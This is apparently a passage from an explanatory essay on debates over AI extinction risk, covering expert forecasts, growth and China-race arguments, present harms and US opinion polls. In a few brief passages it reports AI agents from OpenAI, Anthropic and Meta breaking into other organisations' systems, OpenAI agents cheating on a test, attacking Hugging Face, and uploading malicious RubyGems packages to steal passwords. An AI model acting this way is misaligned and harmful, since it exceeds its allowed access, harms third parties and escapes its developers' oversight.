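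Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in the AI safety community a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. Averaging many forecasts does not remove a bias that most of the forecasters share. The logarithmic score also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to guess high. They know there are reasons for underestimation too, but set these aside because they place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a political premise, and someone who puts safety first would place the burden on the developers.

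Published probabilities of an AI catastrophe can mislead even people who distrust them. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. In a single sentence of *Our house is on fire* (September 2026), Bhattacharya and Bera called the mathematical basis for the odds of an AI catastrophe unscientific and the odds themselves high enough to take seriously.

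### What experts have estimated

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, made the most careful attempt to collect such estimates. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, as Hadshar describes. They were 89 experts in various fields and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records on questions such as elections and wars. The participants tried to persuade one another. Because forecasts for 2100 could not be scored yet, the organisers rewarded participants partly for predicting one another's forecasts.

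| Source | Who answered | Question | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at leading AI conferences | Extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,489 AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 10% |

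The medians don't show how widely the estimates varied. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. In the AI Impacts survey of 2023, around 40% of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance. The wording of the question also affected the answers in that survey. The 5% median came from a question about AI in general. When AI Impacts asked other respondents only about cases in which humans lose control of AI, the median was 10%, even though the narrower event cannot be more likely.

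In the earlier illustration of the precautionary argument, a costly precaution was worth taking if the probability of extinction was above 1%. The AI experts' median estimate is above 1% and the superforecasters' is below it, so the decision depends on which group a government listens to. Narayanan and Kapoor would give more weight to the superforecasters, because past research found that trained forecasters do better than specialists, though they think even the superforecasters' 0.38% could be far too high.

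Later work by the Institute weakens the case for that preference. When it checked the tournament's short-range questions, it found both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Their extinction estimate could still be right, since fast progress need not be lethal, but they made it a month before ChatGPT came out, when they expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. The superforecaster label may also have been applied loosely. One self-described participant, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, believed the organisers had counted him as a superforecaster and said he was "really not" one.

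Few people changed their minds through discussion during the tournament, even though the organisers paid them to persuade others. In a follow-up study, the Institute traced many of the disagreements between the groups to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

### Tool or agent

A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), gives some idea of those worldviews. Field emailed 1,090 people who work on machine learning or AI safety, and 111 took part, two thirds of them academics. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements rather than estimating probabilities. Most (77%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, and 42% thought human-level AI was too distant to worry about. Their answers clustered around two views of AI, as a controllable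 tool or as an uncontrollable agent.

Field found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. He suggested that much scepticism comes from not having read the research. His experiment gives that idea little support, because respondents who read a short passage on AI risk barely changed their views. The link could also arise because people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to study it. Fewer than a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, and Field reached most of them through a fellowship programme he had attended.

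Yann LeCun is the best-known defender of the tool picture, and Field cites him as putting the probability below 1% in 2023. He argues that being intelligent does not make something want to dominate. In his view, evolution gave that desire to social animals such as humans, whereas engineers choose the goals of their machines. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face are a problem for the claim about engineers, because no engineer had given them the goal of cheating on a test.

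Narayanan and Kapoor developed a related view at length in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools, and object to treating it as a separate species. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. The AI Futures Project replied that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will do things Narayanan and Kapoor consider impossible. Part of this disagreement may be settled soon. If AI research speeds up sharply, as Anthropic has told its investors it might, and the resulting systems still spread slowly and stay under control, that will be strong evidence for the normal-technology view.

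### Acting on a guess

Governments often act on probabilities that nobody can derive. Barack Obama ordered the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound after his advisers gave him widely differing odds that bin Laden was inside. Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, argued in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for rare or unique events can be useful to policymakers, partly because they let others track who predicts AI progress well. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) argued that Narayanan and Kapoor misunderstood Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief and can apply to any event.

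These skeptics accept such probabilities in principle, so the Bayesian complaint largely doesn't apply to them. They object to basing costly public policy on a number nobody can explain. The bin Laden case answers only part of that objection. Obama's advisers disagreed about the odds, but they could point to surveillance of a particular house, and within hours everyone knew whether they had been right. Restrictions on AI would affect whole industries for years, and their supporters might never learn whether they had been necessary. Governments can reasonably treat expert guesses as a reason to investigate a danger further, but guesses are a much weaker basis for a costly restriction when equally serious forecasters give estimates both above and below the level of risk that would justify it.

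But the same uncertainty counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay in the newsletter formerly called AI Snake Oil, asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They want policies that do good even if the danger is negligible. Englander agreed but asked that the policies also do good if the danger is high, and the essay gives no reason to reject that requirement.

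Another reader pointed out that a legislator needs to know how much a policy would change the risk. For an asteroid, people can estimate the danger if nobody acts and then the effect of trying to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of building a product that works. Two people could therefore both put the risk at 10% while assuming quite different efforts to prevent the disaster.

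Narayanan and Kapoor see a use for forecasts of AI's capabilities and economic effects, since forecasters can build a track record on such questions, but they think even these forecasts need careful definitions. When they wrote, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it could be more useful to predict changes in the labour market or in military spending on AI, though these are harder to define and measure.

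## The case for putting growth, rivalry with China or present harms first

People can accept that AI might cause extinction and still want governments to deal with something else first. President Trump, his officials and several technology executives put economic growth and American leadership first. Many critics of the industry prioritize the harms AI is already causing. Both groups include people who think the extinction risk is imaginary, but neither position depends on that belief, and the case for each is stronger without it.

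### What a delay would cost

Vice President J. D. Vance made the case for growth to other governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said (The Washington Times, 2025). He thought countries would win it by building things, from power plants to chip factories. He predicted that AI would make people "more productive, more prosperous, and more free" (The Free Press), and warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (Boston Global Forum, *Four Pillars Roundup*, 2025). But he also said that not all safety concerns "go out the window" (Hodges, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, 2025).

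The argument behind the speech is that caution also causes harm. If AI would speed up the search for new drugs, delaying it will mean that some people die who would otherwise have lived, and that everyone earns less in the meantime. Supporters of this view regard those losses as nearly certain and extinction as speculative, so they do not think a government should accept the losses to reduce the risk of extinction.

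Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, thinks fear could make AI less safe. In January 2026 he argued that predictions of doom scare investors and policymakers away from work that would make AI more reliable, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has a problem*.

The losses from delay are less certain than proponents of growth imply. AI's future benefits are forecasts, as extinction is, though people will be able to check them sooner. A pause would also mostly postpone those benefits, while extinction would end them for good. A two-year pause would leave the economy roughly two years behind where it would otherwise have been. That loss is real, but the only irreversible part would be the deaths of people who were waiting for a cure. The case for growth therefore also depends on delay doing little to reduce the risk, which could be true if companies will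 make AI safe without it or a rival country will carry on regardless.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta gave the first of these reasons in a September 2026 post, according to *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026). He wrote that customers will not want agents that ignore their instructions, and that companies are liable if their systems cause harm. He expected trustworthiness to become one of the main things that distinguish models. Meta had delayed its Muse model by several months to work on safety and had not asked anyone else to wait. He also suggested that companies devote most of their computing power to products for people rather than to "racing towards recursive self-improvement". Amazon similarly said it did not see "a choice between progress and safety", according to Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*.

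These incentives work best on faults that customers notice and courts can assess damages for. They are much weaker against a catastrophe. A company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Customers also can't easily punish a hidden fault, because an AI agent might serve them well every day and still behave badly once the stakes were high.

Zuckerberg's premise would be false if companies facing these pressures kept running systems they could not contain. The 2026 break-ins are some evidence that they do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all exposed to lawsuits and angry customers, yet agents from all three still got into other organisations' systems, as The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* recounts. But Meta's delay and OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra show that a company will sometimes slow down on its own.

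### The race with China

A pause would also achieve little if China carried on. Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins" (The Straits Times, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). He rejected Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence, arguing that America should lead the race (Blaze Media, *Most think AI could do this to humanity*, 2026). In Paris, Vance had warned governments not to work on AI with "hostile foreign adversaries" (Stancy, *'Deregulatory flavor'*, 2025).

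Proponents of the strongest version of the China argument accept that advanced AI is dangerous. They argue that if the United States stops and China does not, the dangerous systems will still be built, and a government that Americans have no influence over will decide how to use them. The United States would have given up income and its military advantage without becoming any safer. Even Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fears that an authoritarian state might develop such systems first.

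The argument from rivalry with China assumes that a slowdown could not be mutual. Whether that is true depends on what each government wants. If each would rather race even if the other held back, because it values the lead more than it fears the technology, they face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, and neither could rely on the other's bare promise to slow down. But if each would prefer to slow down as long as the other did (an assurance game), they mainly lack trust, which inspections could provide.

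Which of these situations the two countries are in depends partly on whether leaders in both countries believe the warnings. A government that expects superintelligence to kill the winner along with the loser has no reason to want to win. Trump calls the danger "a hoax", and a president who believes that will see little to gain from a mutual slowdown, which makes a slowdown less likely.

China has at least been willing to talk. Before Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed a system for notifying each other about AI safety, according to BOL News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang pushes back on AI doomsday claims*. Such a system would not limit what either side may build. The premise would clearly be false if China accepted limits that American inspectors could check and then kept to them. It would gain support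 if China refused a serious offer or cheated, but someone has to make the offer first, as Amodei wants democracies to do.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, answered Amodei more bluntly, writing that if the unreleased models were frightening enough, Anthropic should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Geoffrey Irving, who does fear extinction, gives companies the same advice. But Sacks's advice is hard to reconcile with the argument about China, because if every American company took it, the United States would slow down alone, which Trump wants to avoid.

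Huang's position does not fully align with the race against China either. The US and Chinese governments both limit sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips in China, so his company loses customers because of the rivalry. It would also lose customers in a slowdown, because AI developers would need fewer chips. He told CBS News there was a "0% chance" that the world would end in 2030 and called the predictions unscientific, but he has no better method for his estimate than Evan Hubinger has for his of 10%.

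Trump's two main claims are also in some tension. If whoever wins AI wins everything, AI must be extraordinarily powerful, which makes it harder to be sure that nobody could lose control of it. Someone can hold both beliefs by thinking of AI as a tool, like a weapon that decides wars but never fires itself. The race argument then depends on this view of AI, which the agents that attacked Hugging Face have made harder to defend.

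The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, thinks the warnings encouraged the race. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argued that people who announced that world-changing AI was imminent gave the companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that the technology was critical to the nation's survival. This is plausible, but officials were hearing the same thing from the companies' sales staff, and Marcus does not show which of the two persuaded them.

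### Harms that are already here

Critics who put present harms first cite many of them. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* lists lost jobs, stolen intellectual property, large amounts of worthless machine-made content, data centres' huge energy use, and the power that society's infatuation with AI gives a few companies. Futurism adds air pollution from a Memphis data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI, worsening scams, abuse material, and mental breakdowns, some fatal, among heavy users of chatbots that flatter them. Parents and teachers worry about children relying on chatbots, and some schools have banned AI from classrooms.

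Present harms have identifiable victims, and governments already know much about how to remedy them. A regulator can fine a polluter, and a court can compensate a job applicant whom a biased program rejected. Neither has to estimate a probability first, which gives the case for prioritizing present harms an advantage over both the extinction warnings and the promises of growth.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru is one of the best-known advocates of putting present harms first. She left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, and then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. In October 2026 she said that executives were marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves and so avoid liability under existing law, according to Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*.

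The linguist Emily Bender, who wrote the paper on language models with Gebru, objects to the way journalists choose experts. By Prospect's account, she complains that industry insiders are readily believed whether they promise paradise or predict doom, while outside critics are heard only as sceptics. She thinks countering the growing power of technology companies will take "many different kinds of expertise". She is right that engineers have no special knowledge of labour markets or of how companies gain political power, and that is a reason to consult more people. It is not a reason to disregard engineers on whether a superintelligence would be controllable, since experts on those other subjects have no special knowledge of that question.

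Some of these critics also think talk of extinction helps companies avoid responsibility for what they do. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* calls superintelligence an "accountability sink", Dan Davies's term for something that absorbs blame so that no person has to. If people say an AI "went rogue", they may forget to ask who switched it on. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) makes this argument about the recent hacks, claiming that the agents were under their handlers' control all along and that the handlers encouraged them and then stopped paying attention. The article's charge of negligence is fair, but its claim about control is wrong because nobody at OpenAI had told its agents to attack Hugging Face.

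Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said in an interview excerpted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* that AI systems already harm low-wage workers, disabled people and others. She argued that waiting for a threat that also endangers the most privileged person in the world implies that the threats to everyone else "don't matter" until then. This is a strong objection to waiting, but it does not show that extinction matters less, since extinction would kill those same people too, and a government could act on both.

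### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

Critics who call extinction warnings a distraction doubt that a government would act on both extinction risk and present harms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of existential risk "highly convenient" for anyone who would rather not deal with the damage AI already does. She found the timing suspicious because the executives spoke up just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in schools. Prospect quotes Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London, who has written that rules built around "a future fantasy" would mean giving up on governing the technology that exists.

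The argument assumes that attention is fixed, so time spent on extinction is taken from other issues. The Contrarian says almost exactly this when it argues that the more people discuss what AI might decide to do, the less they discuss what its makers are choosing to do now. The assumption is partly true of legislators, because a parliament has a limited number of days and of staff who understand computers. It is less obviously true of the public, because a frightening story about AI may interest people who had never thought about the subject, and they may then notice its other effects. Researchers can test the assumption on individual readers by experiment, but it is harder to test on a legislature.

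The premise would be false if measures against present harms advanced faster after the warnings than before them. There are some signs of this. The Contrarian itself calls it good news that the latest alarm has more lawmakers talking seriously about regulation, and mentions new action by states and cities. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* expected politicians to use the researchers' warnings to call for pauses in building data centres. A pause would help people who live near the sites, whatever the politicians' reason. But hearings and proposals are weak evidence. The federal bill that The Contrarian mentions had stalled, and nobody can say what legislators would have done if there had been fewer warnings in September.

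Gebru raises a problem that would remain even if attention were plentiful. According to MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, she complains that politicians respond to company press releases without consulting independent experts, and that the time between an announcement and a bill from Sanders keeps shrinking. If she is right, fear could lead politicians to pass more laws about AI, but worse ones.

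People who take the extinction warnings seriously reply that present harms and extinction risk are no longer separate. The Nation, a left-wing magazine whose readers might be expected to sympathise with Gebru, told them to be afraid and to "regulate aggressively". It reported that OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a store of code used by programmers worldwide. The researchers who uncovered the attack said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal passwords. OpenAI called the agents' actions benign. An attack on shared software harms people now, and it is also the kind of incident that people who fear extinction have been predicting.

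Independent evaluators, public incident reports and strict liability would help against both rogue agents and ordinary negligence. But a test for whether an agent will escape its developers' control doesn't measure whether a hiring program discriminates, so a government that funded only tests for loss of control would not address Gebru's complaint.

### Where the two views collide

Advocates of growth and critics focused on present harms both resist the extinction warnings, and some in both groups accuse the AI companies calling for a slowdown of trying to escape existing law. Huang said the companies were really "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have". Sacks pointed to their "massive product-liability exposure", and Gebru also thinks they want to avoid existing law. None of the three has shown that Amodei's proposals would have this effect. That would depend on a statute's wording,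 such as whether it let a company that passed an official safety test use the result as a defence in court.

Vance and Gebru disagree about almost everything else. Vance wants more power plants and factories, whereas Gebru thinks the new data centres do terrible environmental damage and are not really necessary (Duran 2026, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*). She also objects to the rivalry with China. Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reports that she argued on CNN that when national security becomes the only framework, governments can take decisions about AI out of public debate. On that view, Trump's race with China distracts from discrimination and corporate power just as much as Jacob Coxon's warning does.

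Trump and Gebru also disagree about how capable AI is. Trump's argument depends on AI being powerful enough to decide which country leads the world. If the systems are as unreliable as Gebru believes, winning the race is worth much less and the promised growth may not happen. But if Trump is right about their power, some of the harms she lists, such as lost work and concentrated corporate power, are likely to get much worse.

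Even if the growth arrives, people may not share in it. Zuckerberg says the benefits of AI should be spread widely, but in an Economist/YouGov poll cited by Futurism, about 64% of Americans thought the general population was unlikely ever to gain economically from AI. Someone who expects to lose their job and gain nothing has little reason to accept any risk for the sake of growth.

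## How many people believe the warnings

In a survey by the magazine The Argument, finished on 3 June 2026, 27% of American voters said AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). Less than four months later, 73% of American adults said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Public opinion is unlikely to have swung that far over one summer, and most of the gap comes from differences in the questions.

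The 2026 polls suggest that about a third of Americans see extinction from AI as likely or as a high risk, and that most of the rest see a smaller risk. The share who expect it within a few years is probably much lower.

Survey results already varied widely in April 2023, when the polling company YouGov found 46% of Americans concerned that AI would end the human race, while Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated that only 9% thought extinction from AI within ten years was even moderately likely. Three later polls reached the public mainly through the news. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) covered one by Yahoo and YouGov, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covered one that the London firm Public First ran for Politico. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI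 is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covered the latest, by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos.

| Poll | Dates | Sample (US) | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens, opt-in panel | Concern about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 18% very, 28% somewhat concerned |
| Rethink Priorities | 21 April 2023 | 2,444 adults, online volunteers | Likelihood that AI causes extinction within 10 years, and within 50 | 9% and 22% at least moderately likely |
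| Rethink Priorities | 2–3 June 2023 | 2,407 adults, online volunteers | Percentage chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 15%, mean 26% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, via Android Central | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults, online | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity someday | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument, via Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likelihood that humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
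| Politico/Public First, via The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults, online | Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, via The Pulse of NH | 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults, probability panel | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% high risk |

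Differences in sampling explain little of this. Quinnipiac's margin of error was 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*, far smaller than the 46-point gap. Rethink Priorities relied on volunteers and tried to correct for this with a statistical model that estimates how answers vary with age, education, party and other traits, then recalculates the result for the actual mix of American adults. The ABC poll used a probability sample, yet the 33% who saw a high risk are close to the 37% of Politico's online respondents who chose "significant" or "almost certain".

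### What counts as believing

Politico's poll alone can produce nearly the whole range. Besides the three answers in the table, 15% of Americans saw a very small risk and 7% saw none, according to 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*. A journalist could therefore accurately report that 17% of Americans think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, that 37% see at least a significant risk, that 63% see at least a moderate one, or that 78% see some risk. The Express Tribune led with the 63%, rounded up to "about two-thirds".

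The 63% and the 27% can both describe the same public, depending on what people mean by "moderate". A risk combines how likely something is with how bad it would be, so someone who gives extinction a 5% chance might well call that a moderate or large risk, but would tell The Argument that extinction is not likely.

The Quinnipiac poll set an even lower threshold. To be counted, respondents only had to be somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially" pose a threat of extinction, which is close to accepting only that extinction is possible.

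Concern also differs from belief. Rethink Priorities complained that YouGov's respondents could have been reporting how probable they thought the outcome was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, concern and perceived likelihood did differ for some threats. For example, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity but only 42% were concerned about it, perhaps because many believers do not regard it as something to fear. For AI, however, the two measures nearly matched, with 44% calling it likely and 46% concerned. The difference between concern and likelihood therefore cannot explain much of the gap between The Argument's figure and Quinnipiac's, and the phrase "could potentially threaten" probably explains more.

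The time limit in the question also makes a large difference. Rethink Priorities found that 9% of people thought extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. YouGov's question had no deadline, so people could agree even if they were thinking of the distant future. Jacob Coxon's warning concerned the end of this decade, so the 9% is the closest match in the table. But that figure is more than three years old and predates the capable agents of 2026 and the warnings about them.

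Asking for a percentage brings other problems. In its June 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities found a mean estimate of 26%, a median of 15% and a most common answer of about 1%. As in the AI Impacts survey, a minority with high estimates pulled up the mean. Only 13% of the public answered zero, whereas in April about two thirds had chosen "not at all likely". This may be partly because the June question covered a longer period, but people may also call a 1% chance "not at all likely". Rethink Priorities cautioned that respondents may not fully understand what different percentages imply. The public's median was still three times that of the AI researchers surveyed the same year, even though the researchers' question covered more than extinction.

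The way a poll describes AI can also affect the answers. In January 2023, Monmouth University described it as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later, a Rethink Priorities poll put the figure at 48%. Rethink Priorities suspected that Monmouth's phrase had made people imagine a hostile machine, but its own poll also offered more answer options, which may explain part of the difference.

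Some changes in survey design hardly affect the results. In its first poll of April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults about extinction after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics said this could have frightened people into agreeing. YouGov then moved that question later, let respondents say that extinction by AI was impossible, and listed AI with eight other threats. Again 46% were concerned, and 10% called it impossible, which suggests that question order made little difference in this case.

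### AI alone or in a list

Few people choose AI when they have to choose between threats. When Rethink Priorities asked in April 2023 for the single most likely cause of human extinction, about 4% of respondents named AI, 42% named nuclear war and 8% named a pandemic. YouGov (2025) let 1,128 people pick up to three causes that August, and 16% included robots or AI while 55% included nuclear war. The higher figure for AI doesn't show that fear grew, because YouGov's respondents could pick more causes.

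These results are consistent with the higher figures, because someone can think AI is quite likely to end humanity and nuclear war is even more likely to. YouGov's redesigned poll measured concern about each threat separately. AI ranked fifth of nine, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%), but ahead of asteroids (37%) and alien invasion (25%).

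Polls that list several threats also show how easily naming a threat raises concern. In the same poll, 43% were concerned about the human race ending from any cause, fewer than were concerned about it ending because of AI or because of nuclear weapons. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more likely than the broader one that includes it. The same effect probably raises the figure in every poll that asks about AI alone, including Quinnipiac's.

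In the ABC poll, extinction came last among the risks that people rated, with 33% seeing a high risk of it. Far more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%) or leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62%). Still, about as many people saw a high risk of extinction as saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier (34%).

### Machines or the people who use them

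Most insiders who warn of extinction fear that people will lose control of AI, but most of the public worries more about people using it to do harm. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The 73% who were concerned about human survival must include many who mainly fear terrorists, governments or criminals.

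The Yahoo poll shows a similar pattern. In it, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity someday, and 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. The two figures add up to 114%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 14% of respondents gave both answers. Someone who fears AI as a weapon could consistently hold both views, but some people may also agree with whatever a pollster puts to them.

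However, a forced choice doesn't show how many people fear both dangers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in mid-September that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Harming people falls well short of killing everyone, but the finding suggests that more people fear autonomous AI than the third who rank it first.

The answers may partly express a general dislike of AI. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* read the Politico result as a reminder of "the almost unfathomable depth of negative opinion about AI", and denied that majority opinion is a good guide to the real risk. But dislike cannot be the whole explanation, because frequent users of AI were more concerned than non-users, and they are unlikely to be the people most hostile to it. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools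 at least somewhat often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used them.

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities tested whether people were hiding their fear of extinction by asking them to guess how many Americans thought it at least moderately likely within ten years. People who are embarrassed to admit a belief may still attribute it to others. The median guess was 13% and the average 18%, compared with the 9% who said they thought so themselves. Some people may have been hiding their fear, or they may have overestimated other people's. When asked about their daily lives, 72% said they worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects.

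### Whether belief has risen

Only a repeated question can show a trend, and Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI are rare. The two recurring YouGov surveys it tracks ask about losing jobs to automation and about robots surpassing human intelligence. For extinction, the best series comes from YouGov's question about the end of the human race:

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
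|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The November 2023 figure is from YouGov (2023), the late 2024 figure is from MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI*, and both 2025 figures are from YouGov (2025). The ten-point fall between April 2023 and late 2024 is too large to be chance. The recovery in 2025 is less certain. YouGov gave a margin of error of about 4 points for June, and if the March poll had a similar margin, the margin for the change between them is 5 to 6 points, which the six-point rise only just exceeds. Concern was high soon after the release of ChatGPT and the call for a six-month pause, dropped while AI was becoming familiar, and then returned roughly to its November 2023 level. Concern appears to be growing only if the series starts in 2024 rather than April 2023.

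By September 2026, concern had probably passed its earlier peak. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The national figure must have risen unless concern among moderates fell sharply.

It is much harder to tell whether the events of September caused any of this. The comparison among liberals spans three years in which AI changed enormously. The Argument's 27% in June and ABC's 33% in October come from polls that used different standards ("likely" and "high risk") and sampled different populations (registered voters and all adults), so the gap between them doesn't show that Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's essay frightened people.

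Quinnipiac asked the same question before and after those events, though it was about daily life and not extinction. In late September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. If the warnings had transformed how people see AI, that figure should have moved. But the warnings could have made people think about extinction without changing what they expect from AI in their daily lives.

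General pessimism had already levelled off before September. The share who expected AI's effects on society to be negative climbed from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% when YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 citizens in the spring. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found similar stability in a probability panel of about 1,300 adults, most of whom were interviewed twice. Between February–March and June–July, the share who expected AI to affect the United States negatively went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. Views on data centres did shift over the same months, with the share who opposed new ones in their own area rising from 49% to 61%.

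### Party, age and experience of AI

Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to believe the warnings. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The gap was narrower in Politico's poll, where 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who voted for Donald Trump saw at least a moderate risk. According to The Blaze, 17% of each group thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The two groups differed most over "significant" risk, which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose.

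This division is recent. In 2023 conservatives were, if anything, slightly more concerned than liberals. Trump has called the danger a hoax, but conservative concern in YouGov's series has not fallen since then, so there is little sign that he changed his supporters' minds. The gap opened because liberals became more worried. A broader distrust of technology may be part of the reason. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race.

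The partisan pattern can reverse when polls ask people to choose from a list of threats. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats put AI among their three most likely causes of extinction. Climate change was picked by 56% of Democrats, compared with 12% of Republicans. With only two choices left, a Democrat who feared both could easily leave AI off. Rethink Priorities found a similar pattern in April 2023, when about 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats named AI as the most likely cause.

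Young people worry more than old people about AI ending humanity. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about it, twice the share among those 65 and older. This is partly because young people are more likely to expect disaster of some kind. In the youngest group, 30% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade, compared with 13% of the oldest. However, the two groups were equally concerned about nuclear weapons and world war. When Rethink Priorities asked people about the Statement on AI Risk in June 2023, 59% of all adults agreed with it, but the youngest adults were the most likely to disagree. People can worry about extinction and still disagree with the Statement, because it says that reducing the risk should be a global priority.

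Young adults have since become more negative about AI in general. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of 18- to 29-year-olds believed AI does more harm than good, up from 30% in 2023. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, also reported growing concern in this group and linked it to jobs.

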